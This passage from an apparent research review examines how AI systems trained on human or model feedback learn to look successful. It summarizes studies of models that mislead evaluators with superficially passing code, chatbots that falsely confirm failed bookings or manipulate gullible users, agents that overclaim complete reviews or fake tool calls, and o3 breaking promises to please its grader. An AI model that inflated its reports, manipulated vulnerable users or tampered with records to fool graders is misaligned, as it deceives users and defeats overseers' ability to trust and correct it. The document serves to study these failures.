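The CUDA example fails this test because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values she places on the two kinds of success. A reward function that assigns a very high reward to success with errors suppressed, and a correspondingly lower one to success without suppression, fits her choices perfectly. In the simulations, a learner with a correct model of her beliefs still learned to hide errors.

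In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and the log shows nothing both when the installation succeeds and when the agent never tries. The true return can be recovered here because the other trajectories all have unambiguous logs, which together determine the step rewards that make up the return for never trying. The evaluator's choices then determine the one remaining unknown. The learner with a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy, while ordinary training did not.

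Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered return. In practice, though, the beliefs are hard to know, because they differ between people and nobody has a complete opinion about every state of a complex system.

### Steps that evaluators see but neglect

The evaluator in this theory adds up every step with its proper weight and goes wrong only because some steps are hidden. If she could read a complete and accurate log, her ratings would be correct. An evaluator with a peak-end bias could read the same log from start to finish and still give too little weight to bad steps in the middle.

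The two problems can produce the same rating, but they need different remedies. White lines helped people who couldn't tell that the hand was missing the object, but they would not have helped someone who saw the hand miss and rated the clip by how smoothly the arm moved. Researchers can tell the problems apart by giving evaluators a complete view, since any neglect that remains comes from how people weigh what they see.

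Many real cases fall in between, because the evaluator could find an error but would have to spend time checking. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this with written answers, where nothing is hidden. The researchers gave language models secret instructions to answer cautiously, assertively or normally. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked each answer for errors. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves.

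| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive answers as the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked only a subset of about 300 answers across five styles and knew what they were testing, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between the two groups' figures grows from about 5 points to 22, which is too large for a few disputed facts to explain.

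Errors also had little effect on people's overall ratings. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error and another group rated the answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. When crowdworkers had just checked an answer for errors, their overall ratings reflected the errors more closely, so part of the problem is that people don't look for errors unless asked.

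The crowdworkers' general impression also affected judgments that should have been independent of it. When the researchers paired an answer with the wrong question, the crowdworkers marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the question. An impressive moment in a conversation might raise the ratings of other moments in the same way, but Hosking and colleagues didn't test this.

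Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, which suggests that training on such ratings would make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did sound more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary. These results are therefore mainly evidence about evaluators. They also concern salience rather than timing, because an assertive tone runs through a whole answer.

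### Programs that pass the tests people write

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the same models before and after training and had people judge both. They used two tasks in which a computer could check the truth:

- *Reading questions.* The model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
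- *Programming problems.* The model wrote a Python program. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

Evaluators earned more for correct judgments, $3 instead of $1.50 for a reading question and up to $9 for a program. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

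For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models, one learned from people's judgments of arguments in the same task and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to fit a reward model, so the researchers imitated how evaluators worked. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, nearly all with simple inputs. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest.

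The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated less strongly with their verdicts, at 0.49.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
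| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540).

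The programming result is the closest match to staging, because the evaluators checked a predictable part of the work. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator tried, although the policy had never seen those tests. These programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on testing.

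In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its mistake was in a clearly separated function where an evaluator could spot it. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, so it was worse where the evaluator wasn't looking. However, the researchers selected this example, and they don't report whether trained programs did worse on average on the remaining tests. The overall results show that training improved appearances much more than substance, but not that it made the hidden parts worse.

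Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On programming, the evaluators also became better calibrated. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

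Finally, they tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on the misleading ones. One possible reason is that the policy had no representation of deceiving anyone and had only learned a style of programming that passes simple tests.

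### A challenge to the result

The experiment may not show what ordinary training does. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviews its code and reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and Carroll also co-authored an experiment that supports the idea. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the author adds that Anthropic's Fable 5 model found shortened inputs and possible bugs in the training algorithm, but he hasn't checked these findings.

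In the original paper, Wen and colleagues' table of training data lists the question, the answer options and the argument as inputs to the task-specific reward model, but not the passage. A reward model without the passage could only reward arguments for sounding right. Training a policy on it would encourage more persuasive arguments but would be unlikely to make the policy more accurate. Human evaluators who could read the passage would give a less distorted signal.

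The bugs don't affect the finding that human evaluators, paid to be accurate, accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. But the critique casts doubt on whether a well-built training process would produce such answers. It also weakens the evidence from the comparison with true correctness, if that comparison used the same code.

Another limitation of the programming experiment is that its reward depended only on two easy tests, so most errors were bound to go unpenalized. The experiment is informative about evaluators who check only simple cases. Evaluators who sometimes try a difficult input would penalize some of the same programs, and a reward model trained on their verdicts might learn to do so too.

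*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In marketplace tests, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the study counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results support the general conclusion that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. The study didn't measure whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' experiment.

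### Training on users' approval

Users who press a thumbs-up button are easier to satisfy with appearances than paid evaluators are, because they aren't trying to grade the system and often can't see what it did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on this kind of approval, using language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

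The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already gone through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of the test situations. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways of earning approval.

In one situation, users asked the chatbot to book a table or a ticket, but the booking system returned an error only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, change the subject, or suggest that the user might not want to go. In one conversation, it congratulated a couple on their anniversary and confirmed a table for two, although the booking had failed.

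The false confirmation is the kind of false success that appears in studies of current coding agents. It is also a clear case of deceptive inflation, because the user can't distinguish a real booking from an invented one. It depends on timing too, but in a different way from peak-end judgments. The user rates the conversation before arriving at the restaurant, so the rating can't reflect the discovery that there is no booking, whereas hindsight feedback would.

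Another situation involved users who were undecided about something harmful, such as skipping the medication that prevents the rejection of a transplanted organ. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks and encourage the harmful choice. Its early message raised the ratings of later ones by influencing the user's experience as well as their impression of its advice. The simulation was designed to make harmful choices pleasant, but the problem is realistic, since one skipped dose may feel fine today and cause damage much later.

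### Behaving well with almost everyone

Williams and colleagues then tested therapy-like conversations in which only a small fraction of users were susceptible, meaning that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their worst impulses. The other users rewarded good advice. The chatbot had notes on each user's history, including character traits such as "gullible" or "independent". Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to behave harmfully towards them and appropriately towards everyone else.

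The researchers illustrate this with two almost identical users, both chefs who had lost their temper at work and at home. The chatbot praised the independent one for facing up to his anger and offered to explore its causes. It told the gullible one that his staff and family were weak and that he needed to assert his dominance.

Manipulation that occurs in few conversations is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the manipulative chatbots and the original, and showed none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

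A policy could presumably learn to adapt to evaluators' attention in the same way. If some users read every message and others only skim the last one, the policy that wins the most approval would put equal effort into every message for the careful readers and concentrate on the last message for the skimmers. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment varied what users liked, not how they read. Paid evaluators are better protected, since the chatbot usually has no information about who will rate it and can only exploit habits that most of them share, such as a bias towards endings, if it is widespread.

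The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into each round. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly decreased. The chatbot did better on the standard tests, however, so its scores overstated how much safer it had become.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one conversation, a user thinking about a film festival mentioned that subtitles might be tiring. After training with the filter, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film first, without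 mentioning that the ticket system had failed. Like the users, the filter approved of messages that looked harmless.

This experiment used only simulated users, whose instructions made them exploitable, so it shows what a policy learns from such users but not how common they are among real people. It also doesn't show how a policy would distribute its effort over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two.

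### Small models and deployed ones

All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and most are small. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, and Williams and colleagues' main model had 8 billion. Better models could make the problem smaller or larger. When a model can solve a programming problem, it has no failure to disguise, and correct work is its most reliable way to earn approval. But developers also give better models harder tasks, where evaluators can check less of the work, and a better model can learn more about its evaluators from the same ratings.

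Some evidence comes from GPT-4o, a large deployed system. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The same paper describes a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human evaluators tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that optimising for a model of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Flattery exploits what people like to hear, so these cases again concern salience and not the order of events.

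The GPT-4o case came to light because the flattery was obvious. Companies can withdraw a model when its faults are easy to notice, so the faults that remain in deployed systems will tend to be those that users and developers overlook. A chatbot that flatters in every message is much easier to catch than one that does slightly worse work in the middle of a long task and finishes well.

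## Do AI agents present unfinished work as finished, and did grading teach them to?

Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a program rarely watches it work. The agent may open hundreds of files and run commands for an hour before it writes a report of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers often hand over a task, come back to such a report, and use it to decide what to check and what to accept. An agent that resumes the job in a fresh session also depends on records of the earlier work.

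Most users therefore judge an agent by its ending, the final message, which is often the only part of the episode they read. They have to guess at the rest, like the evaluators in Lang and colleagues' theory, so a better final message can raise the rating regardless of what came before it. Users can sometimes correct their first impression by running the software, but they have nothing to run when the agent delivers a review that reports no problems.

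A false success is a report that contradicts the state of the system, whereas an *overclaim* contradicts the record of what the agent did. If an agent reads 60 of 100 files, finds the only bug and says it read all 100, it has overclaimed, even though its review succeeded.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test for overclaims with five review tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a check of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release payments software, a sign-off on a collection of mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each task involves at least 100 files. The agent had to write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped its review. The researchers broke no tools and hid no files. Among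 the proprietary models, even the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) could hold the largest collection, which filled 76% of it.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Software then searched the record of each run for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as touched if even one such line from it had reached the agent or any of its helpers. A model judge then compared the agent's instructions and closing message with the list of untouched files.

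In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It disclosed this in only 19.6% of those runs. The other 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the untouched files.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
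| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All twelve models | 67.9% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

The last three columns are shares of the incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't disclose that its review was incomplete, so it would have looked like the most honest model in a test that counted only explicit false claims. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose an incomplete review.

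Each task contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial. These figures pool all tasks and models, so part of the difference may arise because agents overclaimed more in tasks whose defects were harder to find. Still, reading the relevant lines clearly mattered, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all of those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't.

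Some agents approved work after reading a defect in it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, and in some runs it restated the bad step in its correct form and then certified the proof. In those runs it reported that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of it. If so, these false reports could be honest mistakes.

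In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are copies that each take part of a job. Requiring subagents rather than prohibiting them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. A user would be better off with subagents, even though an incomplete review was less likely to come with a warning.

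These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. A sensible reviewer may search for the risky parts of a program and ignore the rest, so leaving files unread isn't always a fault, but misreporting what was read is. The benchmark shows that agents' final reports made their work look better than it was, but not that agents shifted effort from the work to the report.

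### Reports in everyday work

Yang and colleagues looked for similar problems in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They began with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. The rest misreported observations, credited work to the wrong place or gave faulty technical explanations, and a few fell into more than one category.

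The 69.3% describes the mix of faults that agents admitted, not how often they make false claims. In a separate random sample of 435 reports, the researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2%. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or did not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true.

Agents often made these claims after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, and the request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

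An agent can make either mistake without a habit of bluffing, and conversations alone can't show whether different training would have prevented it. After a user challenged a false report, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median was 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. A company that trained on users' reactions would therefore penalise only the false claims that users catch.

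### The closings that convince model judges

Companies increasingly use other models to grade agents, and these models could read the whole record. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether such graders notice false success. The main data came from tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and software checks the final state of the database. The eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 episodes.

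| Customer service | Failed episodes | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In a typical false success, an airline agent told the customer that a $686 refund was on its way when the database had no record of one. Advani sorted the closing messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and people who read 200 of them agreed with the result 91.5% of the time. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason in writing that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

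Unlike the other customers, the telecom customers could check the system themselves. If the agent falsely claimed success, the customer would soon reply that the phone still didn't work, and the conversation would continue until the agent fixed the problem or gave up. This may explain the 3% rate even if the agent showed no restraint. But the rate rests on 15 cases in one type of service, and Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused it.

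In AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents handle email, payments and other personal tasks, agents record either success or failure in a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent recorded success. This figure covers only two agent designs that sometimes reported failure, running on older models such as GPT-4o. The share was 88.2% on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. That doesn't fit well with the idea that agents bluff mainly when a task is hard, though an agent that fails an easy task may not have noticed the failure.

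Advani then asked five models to judge 295 of the customer-service episodes and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. With the full conversation, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576.

Confident language was part of the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated episodes with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 closer to "completed" than episodes whose closings admitted failure, regardless of the real outcome. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an agent that admits failure has usually failed. Trusting a confident closing is usually reasonable too, because the benchmark had 8,146 real successes and only 616 false ones. If every successful agent closed confidently, a judge that believed all confident closings would be correct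 about 93% of the time. That judge would look accurate in an ordinary test but give every false success full marks.

Hiding the closing message raised the best score only from 0.576 to 0.640, and one judge did slightly worse without it, so the message was not the whole cause. Removing everything the agent had written, which left only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs, gave a best score of 0.605. In AppWorld, where there were no closing messages, the best judge scored 0.537. Advani found that judges there took longer and more complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success.

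The rest of the conversation did contain useful evidence. A simple program that learned which words and word pairs go with false success reached 0.924 without the closing message and 0.934 from the closing message alone. Some test episodes involved the same tasks as its training examples, which made detection easier. On unfamiliar tasks, a version that used closing messages scored about 0.83, still well above any judge. When the program and the best judge each flagged the most suspicious 10% of episodes, the program caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%.

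These judges were models, so the results don't measure human peak-end bias. They were also older models. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the record of its work, and asked whether the report made any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unfaithful. With guidance based on the types of false claim the researchers had found, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. Comparing a report with a record may be easier than inferring the state of a database, but the improvement suggests that telling a judge what to look for can overcome much of the problem.

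### How grading could have taught it

In April 2026, before OverclaimBench or Advani's study appeared, Ryan Greenblatt set out an explanation in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks, and found that the models often skipped parts of the work, played down problems and stopped early while implying that they had finished. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other goals.

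In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its tasks could run side by side and stop partway through. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. Existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

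Quick admissions like this one were common. They suggest that the model had the information when it wrote its misleading summary, which makes a simple oversight less likely. They don't prove this, because a question can prompt a model to recheck its record. Similarly, Greenblatt thinks the agents' explanations for stopping early may tell him little more than another AI's reading of the transcript would.

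The parts that agents skipped were typically harder, more likely to go wrong and difficult to check automatically. Greenblatt guesses that training on such tasks rewarded agents for leaving out work that might visibly fail, without saying so. This would be staging, although the agents neglect work that the grader can't easily check, wherever it falls in the episode. Before agents could stop, he made them print a sentence confirming that they had completed a checklist. They sometimes printed it without completing the checklist.

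He also had other AI agents review the work. They helped, but the write-ups often led them to overestimate what had been achieved. Their assessments could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better. A developer who used such reviews as rewards would strengthen the habit of overstating results.

Greenblatt notes that his evidence comes mainly from his own work, which is harder and less closely supervised than most people's, and that in many cases he couldn't tell whether a bad incentive or a lack of ability was to blame. Some early stopping may have come from training that penalised long answers or cut agents off when they ran out of context. He doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks similarly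 close to the limit of what models can do, and about 45% that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely to persist where even experts struggle to check the work.

OpenAI has given a similar explanation for its o3 model. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company's GPT-5 system card (a report published with a new model) attributes o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. This explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because OpenAI can inspect its own graders. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure.

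The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and they still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Nobody ran the same models without the training, so this result doesn't show that the training had no effect. The training may also have taught the models to say when a task is impossible, but not to say when they read only half the files in a task they could have finished.

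Rewards from a model judge have produced false assurances in at least one other system. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to imitate the output of software tools. It began adding assurances of success to its imitations, which raised its scores from the judge without making the imitations more accurate. But persuasive wording doesn't always win over a judge. In another experiment Yang and colleagues describe, fixed persuasive answers that contained no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

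### If the graders were never fooled

Overclaiming could also arise even if training never rewarded a false report. Smyth and colleagues describe a rival explanation based on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. Suppose that every training task was short enough for the agent to finish easily. It would always do the work and then report it, so a model that aimed to finish tasks and a model that aimed to report tasks as finished would behave identically. They would behave differently only after release, when a user asked for a review of 240 proofs and claiming to have read them took much less effort than reading them.

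Under both explanations, training failed to separate doing the work from reporting it, but the remedies differ. If graders rewarded false reports, developers need graders that compare the report with the record of what the agent did. If false reports never came up in training, better graders would have had nothing to penalise, and developers need longer and duller training tasks in which the agent is more likely to skip something. A developer could tell which explanation applies by searching its training runs for false completion claims and checking what rewards they earned.

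Training often gives one score to a whole run, which could add to either problem. If a run contains good work and a false sentence in the final report, a high score makes both more likely. High scores reinforce honest sentences in the same way, so this scoring favours overclaiming only when runs with false reports score better on average than similar runs with honest ones.

Letting graders see the record also gives agents a reason to tamper with it. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that some of the agents expected the scorer to inspect their records and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

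### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If grading shaped a model's honesty, changing its beliefs about the grader might change how honest it is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

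The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one collection, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other collection swaps these preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each collection. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted and never showed an AI acting on it.
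3. They gave both copies a programming task in which the agent had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

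The leadership wanted honesty whenever the grader wanted completion, so a model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version did what the grader wanted. In one transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and broke its promise.

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that graders reward completion therefore changed little, while learning that they reward honesty made it keep the promise nearly every time. One would expect this if ordinary training had already taught it that graders care about completion. The early version broke the promise less often after seeing either collection of documents than before. The comparison shows that the model's behaviour came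 to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but not that training made it less honest overall.

The same pattern appeared in a task closer to false work reporting, where the agent could succeed only by falsifying figures in a report to regulators. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to follow the grader against users, the leadership or a fictional European law grew during training, while behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. OpenAI reports a related trend on its alignment blog, where o3 reasoned more about how tasks are graded as this kind of training went on.

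Højmark and colleagues also compared two other models with copies that Redwood had trained on flawed programming tests, where the copies learned to earn rewards by editing the tests instead of solving the problems. When the researchers reversed the grader's supposed preference between two styles of code, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, and its test-editing copy by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the copy. The researchers knew what had changed in training, so this is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model respond more to its grader's preferences, although they measured coding style rather than honesty.

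The o3 results come from a single training run, and the versions tested were never released to users. Training on invented documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, though the researchers found that this didn't fully explain the results. The graders were also automated rather than human. The experiment supports the view that grading can shape when a model is honest, but it didn't measure whether an agent would stop overclaiming if it believed that graders compare reports with records.

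### What companies report about newer models

Developers have started to test their own models for false completion claims. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models report scores for such claims, and that Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

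Reports on later models are mixed and less specific. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and a false claim to have finished may not be serious enough to be flagged. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false, but an agent can overclaim without being instructed to.

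The most encouraging figure is Claude Fable 5's 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Both rates come from Fable 5's system card, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 misled users in 40 of its 100 runs. Both results can be right, because the tests differ and OverclaimBench deliberately uses long, tedious reviews. Greenblatt had warned of such a gap months earlier, arguing that companies improve their models on the measures they already have, while the problem is worst on tasks at the edge of what a model can do.

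## What does a policy neglect when only the outcome is judged?

A false success leaves the user with a confident message and an unfinished task, which an evaluator can discover by testing the result. An agent can also finish the task exactly as the user wanted, but skip a safety check, break a rule or mislead someone along the way. Testing the result doesn't expose these faults, so an evaluator who judges only the outcome gives the agent full marks.

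People judge by outcomes even when they have everything they need to judge the decision. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. Twenty students rated the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information both times. Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias too.

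*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case, and found the same bias. Expertise doesn't remove it. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave experienced anaesthesiologists pairs of cases that differed only in how badly the patient was hurt. The anaesthesiologists judged the care more harshly when the injury was severe.

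### Luck averages out

Outcome bias is unfair to a physician who is judged on one patient, but it does less damage when evaluators rate a policy over many episodes. Suppose an evaluator looks only at whether patients survive and compares two policies that choose operations with the same benefit. Under one policy 8% of patients die, and under the other 4% die. After 300 operations under each, the expected numbers of deaths are 24 and 12, and the safer policy will have fewer deaths about 98% of the time. Counting deaths can also correct an evaluator's earlier misjudgment of the risks.

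Averaging ratings accounts for harm only if the harm affects those ratings. It misses harm that nobody counts as part of the outcome, and harm so rare that it doesn't occur in any of the rated episodes.

### A disaster once in a thousand uses

Suppose an agent that clears disk space can delete old files without checking whether anyone still needs them. Skipping the check saves 1 unit of time or money. Once in 1,000 uses, someone does need the files, and the loss is 5,000 units. On average, each use loses 5 units and saves 1, for a net loss of 4. But if the agent skips the check in 500 rated episodes, the chance that none ends in disaster is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 0.61. In that case the shortcut looks better in every episode, and the policy learns to take it.

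If the sample does contain one disaster, the shortcut appears to lose 9 units per use, more than twice the true figure. The estimate is therefore right on average, but most samples of this size make the shortcut look beneficial. A developer would need about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. An evaluator who watches the agent work and knows the risk could deduct 5 units for the missing check in the first episode.

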